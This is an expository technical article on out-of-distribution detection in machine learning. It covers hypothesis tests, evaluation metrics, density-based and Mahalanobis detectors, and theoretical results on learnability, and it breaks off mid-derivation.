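# Distributional assumptions in out-of-distribution detection, and why density estimates fail when training data are scarce

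## Novelty detection as a statistical test

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, also called novelty detection, is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. A distribution is the probability law that determines which inputs are common, which are rare and which never occur. Inputs from the training data's distribution are called in-distribution, while OOD inputs come from some other distribution, which usually nobody has specified in advance.

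Novelty detection is needed because a classifier assigns one of its fixed labels to any input, often with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. The network assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

In a more realistic case, from *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network on brain MRI scans to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people. They held back every scan of the same type from one machine, a Siemens Vision, for testing. The two labels still apply, but the images differ from the training scans in ways unrelated to disease. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this a covariate shift. A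 semantic shift instead introduces classes that the training data lacked, such as brains with stroke lesions.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag images from the new scanner. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, because a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog and the classifier should recognise it. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that medical training data are often too scarce for a network to handle such shifts, so detecting the change may be more useful than hoping the network generalises. Statistically, the new scanner's images are OOD because they follow a different distribution, but the hospital has to decide what to do about them.

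Most detectors work on features that a classifier computes from the image, rather than on the image itself. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, write a classifier as two stages. An encoder $h$ turns the input $x$ into a vector of features, and a linear head turns the features into one score per class, $Wh(x)+b$. Detectors use $h(x)$ because it is much smaller than the image and because training has already moved the features of inputs with the same label closer together. A brain scan at one-millimetre resolution has more than a million voxels, whereas the feature vector usually has a few hundred or a few thousand entries.

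Features can also carry information that the final output loses. In a test on surgical video, Gutbrod and colleagues found that their network gave the label "grasper" an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from a different kind of operation, which used robotic instruments. A detector that treats high confidence as a sign that an image is familiar would rank these two groups in the wrong order. But features encode what the training task needed, so they can miss other changes. Moderate smoke in the operating field was hard to detect, probably because it often drifted through parts of the picture with no instrument in them, and the network was trained to recognise instruments.

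### The test and its two errors

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, treat the problem as a standard hypothesis test. The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that an input $x$ comes from the training distribution, and the alternative $H_1$ is that it does not. A detector computes a novelty score $T(x)$, a number that is larger for more novel inputs, and flags $x$ when $T(x)\ge\gamma$ for some threshold $\gamma$.

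Such a rule can err in two ways. The false alarm rate, which statisticians call the type I error, is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags:

$$\alpha = P_{H_0}(T(x)\ge\gamma).$$

The power of the test is the share of OOD inputs it flags, $P_{H_1}(T(x)\ge\gamma)$. The usual procedure is to fix a tolerable false-positive rate $\alpha$, find the threshold $\gamma$ that gives it, and then look for the score $T$ with the most power.

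Haroush and colleagues complain that designers of detectors largely fail to offer meaningful guarantees on errors or to state which hypothesis they test. For a ten-class network, $H_0$ might mean "this input comes from one of the ten classes" or "this input comes from the class that the network predicted". If a test rejects the second hypothesis, the input may still come from another of the ten classes and have been misclassified by the network.

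The hypotheses are also asymmetric, whichever score is used, because $H_0$ specifies a single distribution and $H_1$ includes all others. A detector with a fixed threshold therefore has one false alarm rate, but its power depends on which distribution the novel inputs come from.

### Measuring a detector

Lowering the threshold catches more novel inputs but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots power against false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the AUROC more usefully as the probability that a random OOD input scores as more novel than a random in-distribution one. Chance is 50%, and a figure below 50% means that the score tends to rank inputs the wrong way round. On the Alzheimer's network, with scans from the withheld machine and from a different MRI mode as the novel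 inputs, the top predicted probability had an AUROC of 37%. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features lie from a mean in units of the data's spread, reached 96%.

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that a deployed detector uses only one. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare novel inputs are. Suppose one scan in a hundred is novel, and a detector flags 91% of novel scans and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 scans, it flags 91 novel ones and 495 familiar ones, so 84% of its alarms are false.

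FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold $\gamma$ is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines it this way, with "positive" meaning in-distribution, so a "false positive" is a missed novelty. FPR95 therefore equals 100% minus the power. Its name makes it easy to confuse with the false alarm rate, which is 5% at this threshold for every detector.

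Some researchers reverse the measure by setting the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and reporting the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that researchers switch between the two versions without saying so, even in papers that cite one another. The OpenOOD benchmark has also used both. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, its first version, treat in-distribution inputs as positive, while Zhang and colleagues, in a later version, treat OOD inputs as positive. The reversed measure is a kind of false alarm rate, but setting its threshold requires OOD examples.

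Gutbrod and colleagues mix the two conventions. They define OOD inputs as positive but measure the false positive rate at the threshold where 95% of in-distribution data are classified correctly. Taken literally, this would give 5% for every method. Their published averages range from 12% to 93%, so they presumably computed the share of OOD inputs accepted as in-distribution. Comparing FPR95 across papers requires first checking which rate each paper computed.

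### Near and far novelty

Because power depends on the kind of novelty, benchmarks split OOD data into near OOD, which closely resembles the training data, and far OOD, which clearly differs from it. For the Alzheimer's network, Gutbrod and colleagues classify scans with stroke lesions or brain tumours as near OOD, along with CT scans of the same people. They classify MRI scans of the heart and abdomen as far OOD.

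The gap is large even for recent methods. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector built on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. When the familiar data is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the detector's AUROC is 97% against pictures of textures and 84% against NINCO, a hand-picked near-OOD set.

Some of this gap results from how the datasets were labeled. ImageNet's classes are too varied for Zhang and colleagues to have sorted novel datasets by meaning, so they looked at how well existing detectors did on each dataset and called the hard ones near. The labels also depend on the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured distances between datasets and found that photographs of house numbers are at a middle distance from one common training set and far from another.

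### The best possible test

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out in 1933 what the best test is when both distributions are known. Write $p_{\text{in}}$ for the density of in-distribution inputs, the function that gives the probability per unit volume around each point, and $p_{\text{out}}$ for the density of OOD inputs. The Neyman-Pearson lemma concerns their ratio:

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

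The test flags $x$ when $\Lambda(x)>c$, with $c$ chosen so that the false alarm rate is exactly $\alpha$. No other test with a false alarm rate of $\alpha$ or less has greater power.

It helps to think of $\alpha$ as a budget. Flagging a small region of the input space costs its probability under $p_{\text{in}}$ and buys its probability under $p_{\text{out}}$. The best use of the budget is to buy the regions with the highest return per unit of cost, until the money runs out. The proof is nearly as short. Let $A$ be the region that the ratio test flags and $B$ the region that some rival flags, with false alarm rate $\alpha_B\le\alpha$. The quantity $p_{\text{out}}-c\,p_{\text{in}}$ is positive inside $A$ and nowhere positive outside it, so its integral over $A$ is at least its integral over $B$. Rearranging gives

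$$\text{power}(A)-\text{power}(B)\;\ge\;c\,(\alpha-\alpha_B)\;\ge\;0.$$

Because this holds at every false alarm rate, the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC (Zhang and Wischik, 2022, *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*).

Take a single feature that follows $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, for familiar inputs, and $N(3,1)$ for novel ones. The ratio works out as $\Lambda(x)=e^{3x-4.5}$. It rises with $x$, so a threshold on the ratio amounts to a threshold on $x$ itself. Five per cent of $N(0,1)$ lies above 1.645, which is therefore the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. A novel input exceeds it with probability

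$$1-\Phi(1.645-3)=\Phi(1.355)\approx 0.91,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of $N(0,1)$. So the power is about 91%, FPR95 about 9% and AUROC about 98%. A stricter false alarm rate of 1% moves the threshold to 2.326 and cuts the power to 75%. Nearer novelty costs more still: with novel inputs at $N(1,1)$ and a 5% false alarm rate, the power is only 26%, and that is the best any detector could do with this feature.

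The two versions of FPR95 agree in this example only because the curves are mirror images. If the novel values had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the same threshold rule on $x$ would have an FPR95 of 25% by the usual definition and 61% by the reversed one.

The missed 9% come from the overlap between the two curves. Zhang and colleagues define OOD to exclude such overlap, requiring nearly all the probability of the OOD distribution to fall where the in-distribution has practically none. But their distributions cover inputs and labels together, while a detector receives only the input, and an image can be ambiguous even when its true label is clear.

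### What a real detector lacks

The calculation above used known curves for $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, but a real detector has neither. It has a finite set of training examples from $p_{\text{in}}$ and no samples from $p_{\text{out}}$. In the formal setting of Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, the learner draws samples only from the familiar distribution before deployment. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that $p_{\text{out}}$ is hard to specify because it would have to represent every possible class missing from the training set. Designers use an assumption or a stand-in dataset instead, sometimes without noticing.

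Often there are also too few examples to estimate even the density of familiar data well. The collection behind the Alzheimer's network holds 2,842 scans from 1,378 people, before any selection by diagnosis or scan type. Describing how 512 features vary together takes a covariance matrix with 131,328 distinct entries.

The common approach is a plug-in test, which estimates a density and treats it as the true one. The Neyman-Pearson guarantee does not apply to this test. When a plug-in test performs badly, the cause may be a density model with the wrong shape, unstable parameter estimates or a badly set threshold. These problems are easy to confuse and need different fixes.

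If the assumed distribution has the wrong shape, no setting of its parameters can match the data. Suppose that familiar inputs form two clusters, around $-4$ and $+4$, and someone fits a single normal curve. The curve peaks at 0, where there is hardly any training data, so a novel input at 0 gets the lowest possible novelty score. More data will not fix this, because the fit converges to the same wrong curve. Changing the threshold will not fix it either, because the scores rank inputs in the wrong order.

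Even when the assumed distribution has the right shape, a small sample gives unstable parameter estimates. In the $N(0,1)$ example, estimating the mean from ten inputs gives a standard error of 0.32. An estimate one standard error too low raises the false alarm rate from the nominal 5% to 9%, while one equally far too high lowers it to 2.5% and reduces the power to 85%. With one feature and a one-sided test, the error changes these rates but not the order of the scores. With hundreds of features, errors in the covariance matrix overstate the variance in some directions and understate it in others, which changes the order too. More data does help with unstable parameters, and so does fitting a simpler model.

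A badly set threshold can spoil a detector with excellent scores. In the same example, lowering the threshold from 1.645 to 1.0 raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 16%, but AUROC stays at 98%, so the problem does not show up in a benchmark that reports only AUROC. *DSDE* (2024) sets the threshold from the scores of the training inputs. Haroush and colleagues object to relying on those scores for the final decision because the network was fitted to the training inputs, so their scores may not resemble the scores of new inputs. They instead calibrate the final test on held-out examples. This approach extends conformal prediction, which computes a new input's p-value by ranking its score among the held-out scores.

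## What knowing the densities would settle

A wrong shape and unstable parameters are both errors in estimating $p_{\text{in}}$. Suppose a designer knew the density of familiar inputs exactly and could also compute the detection threshold exactly. The obvious detector would flag every input whose density falls below the threshold $\lambda$, because the training distribution seldom produces such inputs. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, described this low-density rule and demonstrated it on a neural network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Even with the exact density, the rule's performance depends on where the novel inputs fall.

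### The uniform assumption

The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows which novel inputs the low-density rule suits. Suppose $p_{\text{out}}$ has a constant value $k$ throughout a large region that contains nearly all familiar inputs. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{k}{p_{\text{in}}(x)},$$

so flagging inputs with a high ratio is the same as flagging inputs with a low $p_{\text{in}}$. The region has to be bounded, since a constant density over unlimited space can't integrate to one. If familiar inputs follow $N(0,1)$ and novel inputs are uniform between $-10$ and $10$, the low-density rule with a 5% false alarm rate flags everything beyond $\pm1.96$. It catches 80% of the novel inputs, and no other test with that false alarm rate catches more.

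Zhang and Wischik credit Bishop with interpreting a constant $p_{\text{out}}$ in this rule as the assumption that novel inputs could appear anywhere over a wide area. That assumption is false in their own example, where familiar inputs again follow $N(0,1)$ but novel inputs follow $N(0,\varepsilon^2)$ for some small $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the novel inputs have a variance of 0.01 and cluster around zero, where the familiar density peaks. Their average log-density under $p_{\text{in}}$ is $-0.92$, higher than the average of $-1.42$ for familiar inputs.

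The low-density rule still flags inputs beyond $\pm1.96$. For a novel input that is 19.6 standard deviations from the mean, which happens with a probability of about $10^{-85}$. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(x)=10\,e^{-49.5x^2},$$

which is highest at zero, so the best test flags the centre. Familiar inputs land within $\pm0.063$ of zero 5% of the time, and novel inputs do so 47% of the time. The ratio has an AUROC of 94% and the low-density rule has one of 6%, so the rule ranks nearly every pair of inputs the wrong way round.

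The ratio also yields the probability that a particular input is novel, once someone supplies the share $\pi$ of novel inputs among all inputs:

$$P(\text{novel}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\Lambda(x)}{\pi\Lambda(x)+1-\pi}.$$

If 1% of inputs are novel, an input at exactly zero has a 9% chance of being novel, which is the highest chance for any value.

Zhang and Wischik consider the low-density rule a reasonable test for outliers, meaning values that are unusual for the familiar distribution, but a novel input need not be an outlier. They also warn that when there are many features, a high density doesn't mean that training examples lie nearby. With 512 independent features that each follow $N(0,1)$, for example, almost every input lies about 22.6 from the mean, yet the density at the mean is around $10^{111}$ times higher than at a typical input. An input at the mean would therefore get the lowest possible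 novelty score, even though the training set has no examples near it.

A typicality test would catch that input, because it flags log-densities that are unusually far from the average in either direction. In the one-feature example, though, a typicality test applied to single inputs at a 5% false alarm rate flags the same values as the low-density rule, those beyond $\pm1.96$.

### Density depends on the coordinates

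Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection about density itself. They start from the premise that a photograph or a sensor reading is one description of an underlying object or event, and that whether the object or event is novel does not depend on how it is described.

They conclude from this that a detector with unlimited data and model capacity should flag the same objects after any invertible change in how those objects are described, because such a change loses no information. People already expect this of classifiers, which should still label a picture of a dog as a dog after the image file changes format.

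The remaining premise is a fact of calculus. If an invertible function $f$ turns each input $x$ into $z=f(x)$, the density becomes

$$p_Z(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{\left|\det J_f(x)\right|},$$

where the determinant of the Jacobian matrix $J_f$ measures how much $f$ stretches volume around $x$. Stretching a region lowers the density there and squeezing raises it. Since $f$ can stretch different places by different amounts, it can change which of two inputs has the lower density. The low-density rule therefore breaks the principle, and density alone cannot define novelty.

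Suppose two laboratories measure the same concentration, but one records the value and the other records its natural logarithm. Among familiar samples, the logarithm follows $N(0,1)$. At a 5% false alarm rate, the low-density rule on the logarithmic scale flags concentrations below 0.14 or above 7.1. On the original scale, the same rule at the same rate flags concentrations below 0.026 or above 5.2. So the laboratory that uses logarithms flags a sample at 0.1 and accepts one at 6, and the other does the opposite, even though both know the density exactly.

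Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can alter densities almost without restriction. Replacing $x$ by its cumulative probability turns any continuous distribution on a line into a uniform one, where every input has density 1, so the rule cannot rank them. A similar map exists in higher dimensions when the density is positive throughout a convex region. Stretching a single coordinate can even make the new density equal any continuous score that stays above some positive number.

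Requiring a standard form, for example by learning features that follow a standard normal distribution, does not remove this freedom in two or more dimensions. For any two points inside the region, Le Lan and Dinh construct a continuous invertible map that swaps them and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map first makes the distribution uniform, then twists a ball centred on the midpoint of the two points. The twist is half a turn at the points' distance from the midpoint, which swaps them, and decreases towards the edge of the ball. Twisting preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and reversing the first step restores its original form.

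That result applies to more than the low-density rule. The swap leaves the familiar distribution unchanged, so any detector that relies only on that distribution and satisfies the principle must treat the two points alike. Because the points were arbitrary, it must treat all points alike, which makes it useless.

This could be a reason to give up the principle. A classifier can learn from its labels which differences matter, whatever the format of the inputs. A novelty detector has no labels for novel inputs, so its designer may have expressed a view about which differences matter only through the choice of features. Le Lan and Dinh accept that features guide learning when data are limited, but object that designers rarely justify their choice.

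They also show that default coordinates can give odd results. They generate an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black and a few white. The white pixels are rare but almost identical in colour, while the black ones are spread over a volume of colour space a thousand times larger, so the two groups have the same density. The low-density rule accepts both and flags only a particular dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice.

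### Adding a second density

Le Lan and Dinh consider it promising to measure familiar inputs against a fixed background. A density is probability per unit of something, by default per unit of volume in the designer's coordinates. If the designer chooses a background density $p_{\text{bg}}$ and scores inputs by $p_{\text{bg}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant, which cancels. In the example with novel inputs at $N(0,0.01)$, replacing $x$ by its cumulative probability makes the familiar inputs uniform, but the best test still flags the centre, now between 0.475 and 0.525, and catches 47% of the novel inputs.

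Using $p_{\text{bg}}$ in place of $p_{\text{out}}$ means guessing where novel inputs fall. The two laboratories were already making such guesses. One assumed that novel samples spread evenly over concentrations, and the other assumed an even spread over the logarithms of concentrations. They could not have learned which assumption was right from familiar samples, however many they collected.

Zhang and Wischik collect the guesses that researchers have made for images. The most direct is to fit the second density to a large, general collection of pictures, so that the ratio picks out what is special about the training images. Another is to perturb the training images in a way that destroys their content and keeps their background. If content and background are independent, each density is a product of two factors, and the background factor roughly cancels in the ratio. A third option needs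 no second model, because a file compressor implies a density: an image that compresses to $L(x)$ bits gets a density proportional to $2^{-L(x)}$. The novelty score is then

$$-\log_2 p_{\text{in}}(x)-L(x),$$

which corrects for the tendency of simple images to have high densities. Other designers use a model that sees only small patches of an image, and the relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea to features.

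Zhang and Wischik even fit confidence-based detectors into this scheme. A detector that flags inputs when the entropy $H$ of the predicted class probabilities is high, meaning that the probability is spread across classes, amounts to a likelihood ratio test with $p_{\text{out}}(x)\propto e^{H(x)}p_{\text{in}}(x)$. They admit that nobody knows what this distribution looks like. The same construction works for practically any score $T$, by setting $p_{\text{out}}\propto e^{T}p_{\text{in}}$, so writing a detector as a likelihood ratio is no evidence that it works well. Its merit depends on whether the implied $p_{\text{out}}$ resembles the novel inputs that the detector will meet.

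### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Using a ratio seems to double the work, since it calls for two densities where there was one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, avoid estimating either. They label familiar images $y=1$ and background images $y=0$, draw equal numbers of each, and train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule,

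$$\frac{p_{\text{bg}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}=\frac{P(y=0\mid x)}{P(y=1\mid x)},$$

so the classifier's output gives the ratio directly. Unequal numbers would multiply the ratio by a constant, which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.

The method works poorly when the two groups hardly overlap, because a classifier can then separate them perfectly by some superficial cue, and its output reveals little about the size of the ratio. Researchers call this problem the density chasm. Zhang and colleagues mix the familiar images into the background set, which keeps the ratio bounded without changing the ranking. They also add the same random noise to both groups, because noise in the background group alone would itself be a cue. In their tests, this made the AUROC much more stable from one round of training to the next.

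The experiment compared two backgrounds, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, as the familiar data. One background contained crops from the training images, enlarged to full size, which keep local texture but lose overall shape. The other contained 300,000 varied pictures from the web.

| Novel images | AUROC, cropped background | AUROC, web background |
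|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Photographs in 100 other classes (CIFAR-100) | 54.7% | 85.9% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 37.0% | 97.3% |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 58.3% | 96.5% |

The familiar images and the method were the same in both columns, so the differences come from the background. Cropping worked for house numbers but did worse than chance for scenes. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, however, the cropped background did better than the web pictures on both house numbers (98.2% to 87.9%) and scenes (95.0% to 83.8%).

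Class ratio estimation removes the need to model $p_{\text{in}}$, which is attractive when familiar examples are scarce. But the classifier still has to learn from those few examples, and a large background set can't make up for missing familiar examples.

### Why no detector works against every kind of novelty

The right background depends on the novel inputs, and the one-feature example shows that no detector does well whatever they are. The table gives the power of three tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate on familiar inputs from $N(0,1)$.

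| Novel inputs | Flag beyond ±1.96 | Flag within ±0.063 | Flag above 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 80% | 0.6% | 42% |
| $N(0,0.01)$ | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| $N(3,1)$ | 85% | 0.1% | 91% |

Each test is the best possible against one kind of novelty and worse against the others. The training data are the same in every row, so they give no basis for choosing a test. Any detector would have zero power if all the novel inputs came from the region it accepts. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath showed similarly in 2021 that no test is guaranteed to beat chance when the alternative is unspecified.

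In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) turn this into a theory of learning. A learner receives $n$ familiar examples and outputs a detector. Given a set of possible pairs of familiar and novel distributions, they call the task learnable if some learner's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the set. They prove that the task is not learnable when the set contains all pairs, unless the family of available detectors is trivial.

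The proof turns on overlap between familiar and novel inputs. For a fixed detector, the error rate is

$$(1-\pi)\,P(\text{false alarm})+\pi\,P(\text{missed novelty}),$$

which is a straight line in the share $\pi$ of novel inputs. Familiar examples carry no information about $\pi$, so the learner has to commit to one detector for all its values. When $\pi=0$, accepting everything gives no errors, and as $\pi$ approaches 1, flagging everything gives almost none. A single detector that was best for every $\pi$ would therefore need an error rate of zero at both ends and, being a straight line, everywhere in between. Overlap makes that impossible. With familiar inputs from $N(0,1)$, novel inputs from $N(3,1)$ and $\pi=0.5$, even the best detector errs 6.7% of the time.

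Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, repeat the analysis for AUROC, which does not depend on $\pi$. Again, no learner approaches the best achievable value for every pair of distributions. The impossibility therefore does not depend on using an error measure that involves $\pi$, which a designer who fixes the false alarm rate in advance never needs to know.

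Even when the two distributions do not overlap, a good detector may not be learnable. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where it places any probability. Two distributions with disjoint supports never produce the same input, so a perfect detector exists, but a learner still has to find it. In ordinary classification, learning is guaranteed if the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Fang and colleagues prove that this condition is not enough in novelty detection, even with disjoint supports. For standard fully connected networks, learning is possible across all pairs of distributions with disjoint supports only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take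 about $10^{7398}$ values, so the theorem provides little practical assurance.

Their positive results require a narrower set of novel distributions. Suppose there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded. Then the task is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single detector comes close to the lowest possible rate of both kinds of error against all the novel distributions under consideration. Under suitable conditions, this holds for far OOD inputs, which they define as inputs separated from the familiar ones by some minimum distance. Near OOD inputs may overlap with familiar ones, and Fang and colleagues leave open when a detector can learn to find them.

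### Conditions that make learning possible

Garov and Chaudhuri examine that gap by relaxing the definition of learning. Fang and colleagues require a single sample size that suffices for every pair of distributions in the set. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability. They add a non-uniform version in which the learner still reaches the required accuracy and stops, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the familiar distribution.

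Disjoint supports alone are not enough even for the weaker version, no matter how large the family of detectors is. After any finite sample, infinitely many pairs of distributions still fit the data, and a learner that guards against all of them must flag a large share of familiar inputs. Every learner has an expected error of at least $\pi(1-\pi)$, or close to it, on some pair. If 10% of inputs are novel, that is 9%, compared with 10% for a detector that accepts everything. The proof also refutes Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension would suffice whenever the family contains a perfect detector.

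Learning becomes possible under further assumptions.

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | No | No |
| Supports at least a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports and a smooth density | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports and a convex familiar region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
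| The same, where familiar inputs also have a density | Yes | No |

A density is smooth here if it is Hölder continuous, meaning that it changes by at most $C\lVert x-y\rVert^{\gamma}$ between any two points $x$ and $y$, for known constants $C$ and $\gamma$. Because the supports are disjoint, $p_{\text{in}}$ is zero wherever novel inputs occur. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is also smooth, it can rise only gradually from there, so any point where it is high must lie some distance from every novel input. The learner estimates the density and accepts inputs where the estimate is high enough, so the low-density rule is justified under these conditions. The rule failed against $N(0,0.01)$ because those novel inputs overlap with the familiar ones.

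Smoothness of $p_{\text{out}}$ also works, but for a different reason. It allows only a little novel probability close to any familiar example, so the learner can safely accept a small ball around each one. Convexity helps less than it appears to, because if nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on a circle and a few lie inside it, the polygon that joins any finite set of examples misses almost all the other familiar inputs.

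Researchers disagree about whether real data have disjoint supports. Garov and Chaudhuri find the assumption plausible for inputs that differ in meaning or style, particularly in the feature space of a well-trained network. Le Lan and Dinh are more sceptical, and point out that even slight Gaussian noise in either distribution gives it positive density everywhere. The other assumptions also depend on the choice of features. A continuous invertible change of coordinates keeps disjoint supports disjoint, but it can change the distance between them and the smoothness of a density.

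The guarantees can also require far more data than most designers have. When the supports are a distance $\tau$ apart, the learner accepts every input within $\tau$ of a training example. If familiar inputs are uniformly distributed over a ball of radius $2\tau$ in 20 dimensions, each training example covers at most $2^{-20}$ of that ball, about a millionth. Accepting 95% of familiar inputs therefore takes nearly a million examples. With 2,842 examples, the number of scans in the collection behind the Alzheimer's network, the learner would flag more than 99% of familiar inputs.

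## The shapes that detectors assume in feature space

No finite set of examples determines a density over hundreds of features, and covering the space with examples, as Garov and Chaudhuri's learner does, takes far too many. Most detectors that estimate a density instead assume that it belongs to a family of densities that differ only in the values of a fixed set of numbers, called parameters. If 20 features follow a normal distribution, then 20 means and 210 variances and covariances give the density everywhere, even in regions with no examples. The assumption matters most in those regions, where there are no examples to check it against.

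*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) places detectors on a scale from such compact descriptions to methods that compare each input with stored examples, like nearest-neighbour detectors.

### The Mahalanobis detector

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) makes the best-known assumption of this kind, that the features $h(x)$ of an existing classifier follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution within each class. Each class $c$ has its own mean $\mu_c$, but all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, called the tied covariance. Each class therefore forms an ellipsoidal cloud, and all the clouds have the same size, shape and orientation. Recent detectors such as *MahaVar* (2026) still build on this model.

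To fit the detector, one first averages the features of the $N_c$ training inputs in each class:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}h(x_i).$$

The tied covariance then comes from the deviations of all $N$ training inputs from their own class means:

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h(x_i)-\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top.$$

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that this is a weighted average of the classes' covariance matrices. Unlike the covariance of the whole dataset, it does not include the distances between classes.

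For a new input, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean,

$$d_c(x)=(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c),$$

and takes the smallest as the novelty score, $T(x)=\min_c d_c(x)$. It flags the input if $T(x)\ge\gamma$.

Suppose there is one class and two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the mean along the first feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $4/4=1$, while an input 2 units away along the second has $4/0.25=16$. If the features are Gaussian, 5% of familiar inputs have a squared distance above 5.99, so a detector with that threshold accepts the first input and flags the second.

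The score is equivalent to a density, because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is $-\tfrac12 d_c(x)$ plus a constant, and with a tied covariance the constant is the same for every class. The detector is therefore a version of the low-density rule and makes the same assumption about novel inputs. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) derives the score as a likelihood ratio test, which makes both assumptions explicit: the classes are Gaussian with a tied covariance, and novel inputs have a constant density.

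The same derivation treats the smallest distance as equivalent to the density of familiar inputs, which is exact only for a single class. With several classes, the density is a sum over all of them. For two equally common classes distributed as $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$, the points 0 and 2 are equally far from their nearest mean, but the density at 0 is nearly twice as high because both classes contribute. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, propose a score called GEM that uses the full sum, with weights when some classes are more common.

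The correction makes little difference in high dimensions. With ten equally common classes, it changes the log-density by at most $\ln 10\approx2.3$, while with 512 Gaussian features, the term $\tfrac12 d_c$ has a standard deviation of 16 among familiar inputs. On CIFAR-10, Morteza and Li measured an average AUROC of 93.23% for GEM, against a previously published 93.24% for the Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-100, the two figures were 82.67% and 82.70%.

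Lee and colleagues also added two techniques that are independent of the Gaussian model. One changes each image slightly to lower its novelty score, and the other combines distances from several layers of the network. Their results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the novel images, show how much the two techniques contribute.

| Detector | Power at a 5% false alarm rate | AUROC |
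|---|---|---|
| Top predicted probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN, an earlier detector that also nudges the image | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| With nudged images | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| With several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| With both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain distance beat the top predicted probability but not ODIN. Lee and colleagues tuned the full version on 1,000 images from the novel dataset itself, which gave it an advantage. When they instead tuned it on adversarial images, which are familiar images altered to fool the classifier, its power fell to 75.8%.

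### What a good classifier says about the density

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian shape by the form of the classifier. Let $r_c$ be the share of familiar inputs in class $c$. Under tied Gaussians, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y=c\mid h)=\frac{r_c\,e^{-d_c/2}}{\sum_k r_k\,e^{-d_k/2}}.$$

Expanding $d_c$ produces a quadratic term, $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, which is the same for every class and cancels. What remains is

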